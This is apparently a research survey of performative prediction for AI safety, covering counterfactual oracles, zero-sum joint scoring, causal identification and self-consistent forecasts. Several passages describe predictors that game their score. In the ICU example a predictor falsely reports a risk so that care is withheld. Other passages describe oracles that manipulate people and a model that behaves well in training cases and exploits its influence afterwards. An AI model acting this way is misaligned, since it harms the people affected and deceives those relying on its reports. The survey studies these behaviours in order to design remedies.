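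In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the oracle must aim only to maximize its reward for the current question, or it might manipulate people now to make later questions easier. The automated scorer must be secure against tampering. The question must have an answer that the scorer can check when nobody has read the prediction. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors would still give the treatment when the prediction is erased unread.

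Finally, the operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Suppose the lender did this and published the second oracle's answer of 0.10. The default rate after the first erasure would then be 0.16, so the first oracle should answer 0.16. If the lender asked another oracle after every erasure, each oracle's correct answer would depend on the next one's. If all the oracles gave the same answer, it would have to be 0.25, the number the design is meant to avoid.

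Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company made 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased before anyone read it. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not in cases where people read the prediction.

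This remaining error follows from the design. Once the network has learned the hidden profits exactly, a published prediction is too low by 30 per cent of the hidden profit. The mean squared error across the 26 companies is then about 19, or a typical error of more than 4 units. More training would not help, because the network already predicts what it was trained to predict. For the company that would have made 6, the self-consistent prediction is 10.5, and nothing in the erasure data would train the network to predict that.

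The loan has the same problem, since publishing 0.10 raises the default rate to 0.16. *Contest*, an online call for good questions to ask such oracles, acknowledges that an answer might mean nothing real to its readers because it describes a world they don't live in. How much this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that people who ask which dangers lie ahead want forecasts that prove false because someone acted on them. A description of what would happen without a warning is useful to them, but much less useful to an investor who needs to know what a share will cost after the forecast appears.

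In an online discussion, *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, commenters raised practical objections. If erasures are rare, the oracle learns slowly. With one erasure per 100 loans, 10,000 loans provide only 100 training examples. Giving the oracle a reward of zero for answers that are not erased might mislead it about which answers are good, although the developer could skip those training steps. A more basic objection was that the design moves the difficulty to the automated scorer, which has to withstand a highly capable system while nobody is allowed to look at that system's output.

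One commenter also asked what the design adds to training a model in isolation and then fixing its weights. The reply was that random erasures keep supplying current data, while old records can go out of date. The erased cases come from the same stream of questions as the cases people read, and if the oracle can't predict which answers will be erased, it can't treat the two kinds differently. This addresses one worry about fixed data, that a model might recognise live questions, but it requires continuing to collect records.

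### Predictors that compete

A predictor sometimes influences the outcome only through a decision that someone makes after reading its forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast is correct, because a forecast above 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error (0.13) is exactly 70 per cent, which denies the patient extra care.

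The unit can instead ask for a separate forecast for each option. The honest answers are 0.90 without extra care and 0.20 with it, and both stay correct whatever the unit does after reading them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves more generally that a correct forecast always exists and doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, provided two conditions hold. The forecast can affect the outcome only through the variables it is conditional on, and nothing confounds the relationship between those variables and the outcome.

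The predictor can still gain by influencing the decision, because the unit can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. If the predictor honestly forecasts a 0.20 risk of death with extra care and 0.90 without it, the unit provides the care, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor falsely reports a risk of 0.95 with extra care, the unit withholds the care and scores the honest forecast of 0.90, for an expected squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false report improves the predictor's expected score but raises the patient's risk of death by 70 percentage points.

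Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor solves this problem if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can be written without specifying which ones are good. Chen and colleagues found that honesty is possible if the decision-maker chooses at random, with some chance of picking each option, but the hospital would then sometimes have to withhold care from patients who need it. Oesterheld and Conitzer would let the predictor choose and reward it for how good the result is. This requires a reliable measure of goodness, which is often the hardest thing to specify.

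In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson instead uses two or more predictors and scores each one against the others. With two predictors, each receives its own score minus its rival's:

$$S_1 = s(p_1, q) - s(p_2, q).$$

Here s is a symmetric, strictly proper score, and q is the true probability under the option chosen. With more than two predictors, each receives its score minus the average score of the others. A predictor that steers the unit towards an easily predictable option also makes the task easier for its rival, so it gains nothing from steering and can gain only by being more accurate.

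Suppose the unit judges each option by the most favourable forecast it receives, then takes the option that looks best. If both predictors falsely report that the risk with extra care is 0.95, the unit withholds that care and both receive zero. If one of them instead reported the honest 0.20, the unit would provide extra care and the honest predictor would beat its rival by (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.5625, so the shared lie is unstable. If both predictors made a bad option look too good, one could correct its forecast without changing the unit's choice, and would again beat its rival.

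Hudson proves that, under this arrangement, the decision-maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, and both predictors report honestly about that option. An equilibrium here is a set of reports in which no predictor would gain by changing only its own. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only those with this zero-sum form can achieve this. Hudson concludes that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build it in.

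The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that the decision-maker follows the chosen rule even when the predictors disagree. But someone who receives two conflicting forecasts may be unwilling to ignore the less favourable one. Averaging the forecasts works with two predictors if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, one honest predictor may be unable to change the average enough. A theorem in the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* covers larger groups if the predictors can coordinate their reports.

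Honest forecasts are harder to get for options that nobody takes, because no outcome tests those forecasts. If the decision-maker picks at random among several acceptable options, the competition rewards honest forecasts about all of them, and the decision-maker doesn't have to risk the terrible ones.

The options also have to be specific enough. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A predictor might then predict that the diner won't enjoy a certain restaurant, so that the diner orders something cheap there and is disappointed. More detailed options leave less room for this, but there may be many of them. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can repeatedly split the options in half and ask which half to keep, so ten comparisons are enough to reduce 1,024 options to one.

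In the loan example, the options could be the numbers the lender might publish, as in the questions put to the Scientist AI. A lender who wants few defaults could then act on the forecasts without giving either predictor a reason to distort them. But the proof only applies if borrowers respond solely to the number the lender chooses. If they can also read the predictors' reports, those reports can influence defaults directly.

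Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker usually chose actions with favorable forecasts. During training, gradients passed through each forecast's effect on the decision, so the models had a direct incentive to manipulate that decision.

Models trained with no remedy became the most accurate about the chosen action, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training prevented this, and both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising. It worked whether a model competed with an exact copy of itself or with a slightly different version, which Hudson made by randomly switching off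 parts of the network.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competing against an exact copy reduced the manipulation about as much as removing the gradient through the decision, as a stop-gradient does. Competing against a slightly different version reduced it faster and further. Changing the score, the decision rule or the number of predictors made no major difference. The environment was small and artificial, and Hudson says the method still needs testing on more complex problems, especially ones with real data.

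### Training where predictions have no effect

All these remedies change the incentives only where predictions can affect outcomes, but most training data record events that the model can't influence. On such data, each remedy trains the model in the same way as an ordinary proper score. A stop-gradient has nothing to block. Every outcome is already like the outcome of an erasure event, because nobody read the model's answer beforehand. Subtracting a rival's score changes nothing, because the model's weights don't affect that score.

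Hudson and Treutlein noted that honest reporting and score-seeking do equally well on such records. Only a score-seeking network would publish 0 for the loan once its answer can affect the borrower, and a score that is always the same for both strategies can't prevent this.

A developer could respond by adding training cases in which predictions do have effects. Collecting enough real human decisions would be too slow and expensive, but simple AI systems could make decisions in many invented situations while the predictors compete under a zero-sum score. Hudson's second experiment partly supports this proposal, since manipulative models changed their behaviour. The proposal works best if the model optimises only for its score on the current prediction. A model that optimised for its score on later predictions could behave well in these training cases and exploit its influence afterwards.

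The model could also learn from the added cases to avoid manipulation only in situations that resemble them. General honesty may be a more natural rule to learn, but Hudson's experiment can't show which rule a model would learn, because its models faced the same kind of artificial decision throughout.

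## Can fixed records teach a model what its own predictions cause?

The fixed-data design estimates how likely default is for each number q that the lender might publish, but the estimates are useful only if the records contain information about how borrowers respond. If the records cover only years in which the lender published nothing, they would look the same whether publishing 0.50 raised the risk to 0.40, left it at 0.10 or lowered it.

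Bengio and colleagues require the data to be informative, meaning that as the number of records grows, they come to provide as much information about the true causal model as all observable data would. But a real dataset is finite, and they acknowledge that their theorems do not show whether it contains enough information for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards. This matters for safety because their guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimate of what a release would cause.

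### When predictions and features move together

Records from a time when some lender did publish predictions look like the obvious remedy. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when such records are enough. They wanted to learn

$$M(x, \hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, do(\hat{Y} = \hat{y})],$$

the average outcome Y for a person with features x if someone sets the published prediction to ŷ. For the loan, M is the response function, extended to different kinds of borrower. It is identifiable if an unlimited supply of the records would be compatible with only one such function.

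Suppose an earlier model published a default probability of 0.10 for every salaried borrower and 0.20 for every self-employed one, and 16 per cent of the first group and 32 per cent of the second defaulted. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly.

| What drives default | Risk with no published number (salaried, self-employed) | Effect of each published point | Salaried default rate if the lender publishes 0.25 |
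|---|---|---|---|
| Features and prediction | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Features only | 0.16, 0.32 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Prediction only | 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0.40 |

A million more records of the same kind would not help, because every salaried borrower saw the same number, 0.10. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that if the old predictions were a fixed function of the features, and predictions do affect outcomes, the records alone cannot identify the effect.

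A Bayesian predictor whose prior gave the three explanations equal weight would still return 0.27 for a published 0.25, and further records of this kind would never change those weights. The 0.27 fairly summarizes the predictor's uncertainty, but it comes from the prior.

Leaving the old predictions out of the data doesn't solve the problem either. A model trained only on features would learn a rate of 0.16 for salaried borrowers and keep returning it after the lender switched to publishing 0.25. Under squared error, the extra loss from such a switch is the square of the feedback strength times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions, which here is 0.36 × 0.0225 = 0.0081.

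### Three ways to separate them

The most direct solution is to add randomness to the published number. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a salaried borrower sees 0.05 or 0.15, and the default rates are 0.13 and 0.19 respectively. The toss had nothing to do with the borrower, so the published number must have caused the difference, and the effect is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. A precise estimate requires many borrowers. The standard error is about 0.16 with 1,000 borrowers in each group and about 0.05 with 10,000.

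Randomisation identifies the effect only for numbers that the old model might have shown to that kind of borrower, so the coin toss cannot establish the effect of publishing 0.25. Some organisations already add random noise to their outputs to protect privacy, and noise that can take any value covers every possible prediction. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that for lenders, random predictions would mean random interest rates, which regulation does not currently allow.

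An unnecessarily complicated past model can also reveal the effect, without any randomness. Let x be the share of available credit that a borrower uses, and suppose that the risk with nothing published is a straight line, 0.2x. The old model, however, published the curve 0.2x + 0.3x². Default rates then follow

$$0.2x + 0.6\,(0.2x + 0.3x^2) = 0.32x + 0.18x^2.$$

If the underlying risk is a straight line, any curve in the default rates must come from the published number, so the effect is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the model that produced the published number overparameterised, because it is more complex than the relationship it had to describe. Their proof also assumes that the prediction's effect is proportional to the published number and adds to the effect of the features.

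This method depends on knowing the shape of the underlying risk. If that risk could be curved, a risk of 0.32x + 0.18x² with no feedback fits the same records. The method also fails once the past model becomes accurate. Under the linear feedback that Hardt analyses, retraining ends with every published number equal to the underlying risk times a constant. The published curve then has the same shape as the underlying risk, so their effects can't be separated. The method relies on the old model's mistakes, which a lender that has retrained for years may have removed.

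The remaining method uses predictions that come in steps. Suppose a lender publishes 0.10 for borrowers whose underlying risk is below 0.20, and 0.30 for those above it. Borrowers just below and just above that line are nearly identical, but they default at rates of 0.26 and 0.38. The published numbers differ by 0.20 and the default rates by 0.12, which again gives a ratio of 0.6. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The result strictly applies only to borrowers near the line, and extends to the rest only if the published number adds the same amount to everyone's risk. Predicting the effect of a number the lender has never published, such as 0.25, requires a further assumption about how the effect changes between 0.10 and 0.30.

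### Tests on census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds the effect in practice by simulating the feedback with census records of 195,665 people in California. Each person's outcome was a weighted sum of their features, plus α times an old model's prediction, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They varied α from 0 to 1. For the test, they used very different predictions from a second model, which was fitted to randomly shuffled incomes. They compared a model that received the old predictions as an input with one that received only the features.

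When the old predictions were a linear function of the features, the model given them as input learned to multiply the old prediction by 1 + α and ignore everything else, which is the "prediction only" explanation in the table above. Its test error was high at every strength of feedback, and higher than that of the model without the predictions.

Each of the three remedies removed this failure. The experimenters added noise to the old predictions, gave the old model squares and products of the features, or rounded its predictions to four values. Each time, the model that received the predictions did as well as one trained directly on data from the test conditions.

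Further runs with α = 0.5 tested how much of each remedy was necessary. In one set, a neural network with three hidden units generated the part of the outcome that did not depend on predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that including the old predictions helped once the old model had more than three hidden units. In the linear version, even a little noise was enough. But with only 5,000 training records, the errors grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually.

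Other experiments, on two census datasets and one credit-scoring dataset, used trained models that had the wrong form. Including the old predictions still improved accuracy at most strengths of feedback, but slightly reduced it when feedback was very weak.

These experiments show that ordinary training can recover the effect when it can be identified from the records. They can't show that real records meet this condition, because the experimenters wrote the feedback rule themselves. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn against taking their results as a general justification for using this method. They add that benchmark datasets seldom include the predictions in use when the outcomes occurred, and none of the three methods works without those predictions.

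### Learning from past decisions

A model might be able to learn what its predictions cause from records that contain no past predictions, if a forecast affects the outcome only by changing someone's decision. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a model that estimated the risk of death for pneumonia patients. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used its scores to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

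Zezulka and Genin would have a model make two predictions for each patient, one with hospital admission and one without. They expect both to remain correct after a doctor reads them, since the doctor's choice determines only which of the two applies. Similarly, in the loan example, if publishing a forecast affects borrowers only through the interest rate, a predictor could learn that effect from past interest rates, even if nobody had ever published one.

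This is probably the best hope for learning the effects of release from ordinary records, but it has two weaknesses. Lenders charged higher rates to borrowers who already looked risky, so the effect of the rate is hard to separate from the effect of the features, as it was for the published number. Forecasts can also affect outcomes in other ways. Zezulka and Genin mention doctors who give less careful treatment after hearing that a patient will do well, and patients who respond worse because a forecast alarmed them. They regard such effects as usually small in hospitals, but a public forecast of a bank's failure works almost entirely through alarm.

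### Mistaking an output for evidence

A predictor can also draw too much from a prediction, by treating its own output as if a better-informed person had produced it. Suppose an illness is bacterial with probability 0.5 and viral otherwise. Doctors, who can tell which it is, prescribe antibiotics in 90 per cent of bacterial cases and 10 per cent of viral ones. A model learns from their records but cannot see the test results that the doctors used. If it reads that a doctor prescribed antibiotics, it should conclude

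$$P(\text{bacterial} \mid \text{antibiotics}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

Suppose the model now writes the prescription itself by imitating the doctors. Half of them prescribed antibiotics, so it does so with probability 0.5, in effect by tossing a coin. If it then conditions on the prescription, its estimate again rises to 0.9, although it has learned nothing about the patient. If it treats the prescription as an intervention, its estimate stays at 0.5.

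The mistake affects later predictions. Suppose antibiotics clear up 80 per cent of bacterial cases within a week, and 40 per cent of viral cases clear up in that time anyway. The deluded model predicts recovery with probability 0.76, but the correct figure is 0.60. If it writes a second prescription, it chooses antibiotics 82 per cent of the time. If it then conditions on that choice too, the probability it assigns to a bacterial illness rises to almost 0.99.

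Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this kind of spiral with five slot machines. One paid out 75 per cent of the time and the other four 25 per cent. The model imitated an expert who chose the best machine in 60 per cent of rounds and each of the others in 10 per cent. In three runs of 20 rounds, the version that conditioned on its own choices settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice. The version that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly choosing the best one.

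Language models can make the same error with their own earlier words. A model that writes "high risk" near the start of a loan report may continue as though an officer with access to the full file had written it. Ortega and colleagues note that the error is small when the context reveals what the expert knew. If the model could see the test results, its own prescription would give it no further information.

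They also describe a way to remove the error through training. The model samples a prescription and continues the case with it. An expert who knows the illness then states what the right prescription would have been, and training scores the probability the model gave to that answer. Over many patients, the model's own prescriptions are unrelated to the illness, so it learns not to draw conclusions from them.

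Fixed records alone can't teach a model what its own predictions cause. Suppose the model withholds antibiotics from a patient whose doctor gave them. The record shows only what happened after the doctor's choice. The developer can't fix this by switching to the record of a patient who received none, because nine in ten of those patients had a viral illness. The model would again learn to treat its own decision as evidence of a viral illness. The problem persists even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of events. Ortega and colleagues concluded in 2021 that training from records alone requires assumptions about the hidden causes, and that how to build in those assumptions was an open problem.

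Bengio and colleagues supply such assumptions through their candidate causal models, and Requirement 3.28 makes the predictor treat releases as interventions. That would keep the probability of a bacterial illness at 0.5. The predictor would still have to learn how well antibiotics work or, in the lending example, how strongly borrowers react to a published number.

### Small cases built for training

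A developer could try to fill this gap by adding small, constructed cases of performative prediction before closing the dataset. For example, a program could draw a random number q, announce it to simulated borrowers who default with probability a + bq, and record the results. The dataset would remain fixed, and because q is random, no record would depend on the output of the predictor being trained.

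Such cases would identify the effect of q within each simulation. Training on them would also penalise a predictor that ignored the announced number or always solved for a self-consistent one. Some cases could include a hidden cause, like the illness in the prescription example, to penalise a predictor that treats q as evidence of that cause.

But the programmer chose b, so the predictor can't learn about real borrowers from it and has to rely on other knowledge of how people behave. The fixed-data design requires causal mechanisms to carry over from a built case to real borrowers, and they do so only if real people respond the way the programmer imagined.

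Small trials with real people would give better estimates, but their results may not hold at a larger scale. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider outcomes that depend partly on the predictions a person's neighbours receive. Suppose that, of the 0.6 effect in the loan example, 0.4 comes from the borrower's own number and 0.2 from the average number in the neighbourhood. A trial that changes one borrower's number at a time would measure 0.4. It would imply a default rate of 0.20 if the lender published 0.25 for everyone, but the actual rate would be 0.25.

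Some effects do not appear in a small trial. Suppose a bank with 10,000 depositors can repay only 2,000 at once, and half of those who read a forecast of its failure withdraw their money. If 100 depositors see the forecast, 50 withdraw and the bank survives. If all 10,000 see it, 5,000 withdraw and the bank fails. A simulation could include such a threshold only if its designer had thought of it, and the predictor would still need data on a real bank's threshold.

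Built cases are therefore more promising for teaching a predictor how to use a stated release than how large the effect will be. Historical records could supply some of these effect sizes. For instance, credit ratings come in grades, so borrowers on either side of a boundary can be compared in the way described earlier. Such evidence is plentiful for loans but scarce for the rare, large social effects that a guardrail would most need to predict.

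### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would compare the effects a predictor expects from releasing its forecasts with what happens when they are released at full scale. An online course provider could run this test, since a random forecast of whether a student will finish does less harm than a random interest rate. The experimenters would train three predictors, each on a different fixed dataset. The first dataset would contain only students who saw no forecast. The second would add simulated cases, and the third would also include data from a small trial that varied the forecast from student to student.

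Each predictor would then predict the completion rate for published forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After that, the provider would randomly assign one of these four forecasts to each of many whole classes, so that classmates could influence one another as they would in ordinary use. Because the assignment is random, no predictor could improve its score by influencing the students. Precision would depend more on the number of classes than on the number of students, since students in one class share a teacher and a timetable.

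If the simulated cases are enough, the predictor trained on them will match the measured rates and the predictor trained without them will not. If the predictor trained on simulated cases changes its answer with the published number but by the wrong amount, it has learned the form of the question but not the size of the effect. If only the predictor with the real trial succeeds, developers will need such trials for each new use. If all three predictors fail, and the forecast has a weaker effect when it varies by student within ordinary classes than when it varies by class, influence between students is a likely reason.

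The experimenters could check for the prescription error at the same time. They would ask each predictor how likely a student is to have failed an earlier course, first without mentioning a published forecast and then with one that was set at random, and the answer should not change.

If the model failed this test, that would be strong evidence against relying on simulated cases, because the effects of course forecasts are among the easier ones to predict. Passing would be weaker evidence that simulated cases work for bank runs or elections, where nobody can assign forecasts at random to hundreds of comparable cases.

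## Which prediction to release when several are self-consistent, or none

A predictor trained towards a posterior has one correct answer to every question, including every question of the form "how likely is default if the lender publishes q?" That still leaves open which q the lender should publish. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the scaffold makes this decision, and it aims for a value that satisfies

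$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\, do(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

The performative prediction consistency constraint requires that if someone sets the published number to q, the predictor's estimate must also be q. For the loan, only 0.25 meets this condition, so the scaffold would publish it.

The constraint compares a forecast with the predictor's estimate of the response, which may be wrong. Suppose the predictor estimates that each published point adds 0.4 points of risk, but it adds 0.6. The scaffold then solves q = 0.1 + 0.4q and publishes 0.167, but the actual default rate among borrowers is 0.2. The examples below assume that the estimate is exact, because deciding what to release is hard even then. As Bengio and colleagues note, several values may satisfy the constraint, or none.

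### When the response has no jumps

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question of whether a self-consistent prediction exists to two 1954 papers, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon. Both papers answered Morgenstern's pessimism about public forecasts by proving that a forecast can influence an event and still be correct.

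For a single probability, at least one self-consistent forecast exists if the response function f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p in that range, and there p = f(p). The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many forecasts that affect one another's outcomes.

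The argument also applies to self-defeating forecasts. If supporters stay home when victory looks certain, a candidate might win with probability 0.8 − 0.6p after a published forecast of p. A forecast of 0.9 would cut the true chance to 0.26, but a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

### When the response jumps

Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose published risk of failure is at least 0.5, and a rescue lowers the bank's probability of failure from 0.9 to 0.1. No forecast is self-consistent, because any forecast below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.4 and any forecast of 0.5 or above is too high by at least 0.4.

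For such cases, Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release a value that comes close to minimising the residual, the gap between the forecast and the predictor's estimate of its result. In the bank example, the smallest residual is 0.400, at a forecast of 0.500. A forecast of 0.499 has a residual only 0.001 larger, but it leaves the bank without a rescue, and the risk of failure is then 90 per cent instead of 10.

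If the forecast affects the bank only through the regulator's decision, separate forecasts for the two options avoid the problem, as they did for the intensive care unit. The risk is 0.1 with a rescue and 0.9 without one, and both figures stay correct whatever the regulator decides after reading them. This remedy doesn't work for jumps that arise from a crowd's behaviour, because there is no single decision to condition on.

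Even when the response is continuous, the self-consistent forecast may be unavailable if forecasts have a limited number of digits. Suppose the risk of failure falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as the forecast rises from 0.500 to 0.501. The self-consistent forecast is about 0.5005. A forecaster who publishes whole percentages can't use it. The nearest options are 0.50, which leads to a risk of 0.9, and 0.51, which leads to a risk of 0.1. Deployed predictions in Bengio and colleagues' design have a fixed number of binary digits, so a steep enough response will cause the same problem.

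Rounding can also add solutions. With three binary digits, the available forecasts are the multiples of 0.125 from 0.125 to 0.875. For the loan, publishing 0.125 leads to a default rate of 0.175, which rounds back to 0.125, and publishing 0.375 leads to 0.325, which rounds back to 0.375. These two forecasts and 0.25 all satisfy the rounded constraint, although only 0.25 satisfies the exact one. With ten digits, the two extra solutions lie within 0.001 of 0.25, so they hardly matter.

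### Answering at random

The same obstacle arises in the theory of computation, where an oracle is a device that a program can consult for answers. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. Such a program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

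Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half. The program outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no, so neither definite answer is right. But if the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the only case in which the definition of a reflective oracle permits a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues use these oracles to define rational agents that treat other agents as ordinary parts of their environment. This connects the oracles with game theory, where a player must also randomise if an opponent would exploit any predictable move.

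The bank's forecaster could do something similar by tossing a coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.500. Before the coin lands, the forecasts are correct on average, because the average forecast is about 0.5 and the bank fails half the time. But the bank's risk of failure is 90 per cent if the forecaster publishes 0.499 and 10 per cent if the forecaster publishes 0.500. Each published number is therefore wrong by about 0.4, so randomising does little to help anyone who has to act on the number they read.

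According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach their answers by revising its guesses indefinitely, perhaps without ever knowing that it has finished, while others are not. So there is more than one reflective oracle, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. The assumption that all players consult the same oracle is also hard to justify, according to the paper. For instance, rival lenders with separately built predictors would have no shared source of randomness.

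Perdomo shows how to find randomised forecasts efficiently, however outcomes respond to them. The forecaster publishes a forecast for one case at a time, sees the outcome and adjusts the forecasting rule. The method uses algorithms whose guarantees hold even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast, so they also hold when the response has jumps. After n cases, the final predictor picks one of the n earlier rules at random for each new case.

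The guarantee covers a list of tests that the forecaster fixes in advance. Each test multiplies the errors by a weight that depends on the case and the forecast, then checks that the average is close to zero. A weight of 1 for everyone tests only whether the forecasts are right on average, which is how Perdomo interprets the 1954 results. A weight of 1 for self-employed borrowers and 0 for others tests that group. With one test and 95 per cent confidence, Perdomo's bound puts the average error below about 0.08 for 10,000 cases and about 0.008 for a million.

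Perdomo's method for a finite list of tests requires each weight to change continuously with the forecast. This matters for the bank because a weight of 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0 for the rest would expose the 0.4 error. A continuous weight chosen in advance gives nearly the same value to two forecasts that are close enough, so their opposite errors cancel.

The method also needs n real releases and uses each outcome to update the rule, which the fixed-data design doesn't allow. A scaffold could run the procedure on the predictor's own estimates of the response without publishing anything, but the guarantee would then apply to those estimates, not the real response.

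### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Now suppose that no regulator intervenes, and that a bank's depositors withdraw their money when they read that it is likely to fail. Let the true risk of failure after a published forecast p be

$$f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9\,(3p^2 - 2p^3).$$

The function f(p) rises from 0.05 at p = 0 to 0.95 at p = 1 and is steepest in the middle, where depositors are least sure what the others will do. The equation f(p) = p has three solutions.

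| Published forecast | Failures among 1,000 such banks | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 59 | 0.056 |
| 0.500 | 500 | 0.250 |
| 0.941 | 941 | 0.056 |

Each of the three forecasts would be exactly right if published. Whoever picks one therefore decides whether 59 banks fail or 941, and comparing the forecast with the outcomes afterwards gives no grounds for objecting to the choice.

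The middle forecast also illustrates Perdomo's negative result that a forecaster can pass every calibration test and still have the highest expected error available. A forecast of 0.500 matches the failure rate, but no other forecast has a larger expected squared error. Preferring lower error would rule out 0.500 but would not decide between 0.059 and 0.941, whose expected errors are equal.

### Choosing by explicit criteria

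Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to have no part in choosing which prediction to release. Under their definition of consequence-invariance, swapping self-consistent solutions of equal prior probability is one of the relabellings that must leave a predictor unchanged. The scaffold must therefore choose, and under Requirement 5.19 it must use explicit, audited criteria. The paper's examples include the training objective, calibration on the old records, the size of the residual, fixed sets of evaluation questions, and the predictor's own estimates of harm.

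Most of these can't distinguish between the bank's three forecasts. The residual is zero for all three. The training objective and calibration on old records assess the predictor, and the same predictor produced all three. Only the harm estimates remain as a way to choose. If the designers have listed bank failure as a harm, the scaffold publishes 0.059, which is surely what most people would want.

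The criterion works here because almost everyone agrees that bank failures are bad. Suppose the same function described a candidate's chance of winning an election, with voters drawn to the likely winner. The scaffold could publish 0.059 or 0.941, and either would be self-consistent, but no definition of harm acceptable to both parties would favour either number. An audit would show which criterion the scaffold used and whether it was applied consistently, but could not make that criterion neutral.

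An audit also has to cover how the scaffold searches for candidates. A natural method starts from some number, uses the predictor to estimate the result of publishing it, tries that result next, and repeats. This search ends at 0.059 from any start below 0.5 and at 0.941 from any start above 0.5. It finds 0.500 only by starting there. A scaffold that started from a default of 0.6 would therefore never reach the forecast with the fewest failures, even if its written criterion were to minimise failures. Checking every value avoids this problem for a single question, since ten binary digits allow only 1,023 forecasts between 0 and 1, but the number of combinations grows rapidly when many forecasts affect one another.

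### Reporting a set of probabilities

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes that an oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice to make among self-consistent answers. Heitzig argues that a capable system could exploit any discretion in that choice. He accepts that the answers will influence people, since that is why people consult an oracle. He also finds it unsatisfactory to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, because that premise is false once someone reads it.

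The rule needs a definition of self-consistency for sets. An obvious one, that the response to a set C should lie in C, is too weak. Heitzig shows this with a startup whose chance of success, once investors read the forecast, can settle at 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet the definition, and neither contains the other, so someone would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but is useless as a forecast because it excludes nothing.

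Heitzig's stronger condition is

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\},$$

where f(C′) is the probability of the event if readers act on the set C′. Someone who is told C may narrow it down to any part of it and act on that part. The condition requires every such reading to lead to a probability in C, and every probability in C to result from some such reading. The empty set counts as a part and stands for a refusal to answer, so C always contains the baseline, the probability of the event when the oracle gives no information.

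Many sets may satisfy the condition, and the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a single smallest set exists, because adding members to C can only add members to the right-hand side. The theorem doesn't require f to be continuous, so the oracle can answer even when no single forecast is self-consistent. Suppose the bank with the regulator fails with probability 0.9 if no forecast appears, and the regulator responds to the midpoint of whatever set it reads. The smallest set is then {0.1, 0.9}.

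Sets with scattered members can be awkward. In one version of the startup example, ambiguity unsettles the founder, and the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points such as 0.31 and 0.40. Heitzig therefore suggests restricting the answers to intervals. The result is easy to compute provided both that the response to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises, and that the response to an interval lies within the range of responses to its members. The reported interval then runs from the baseline to the point where repeated forecasting from there would settle.

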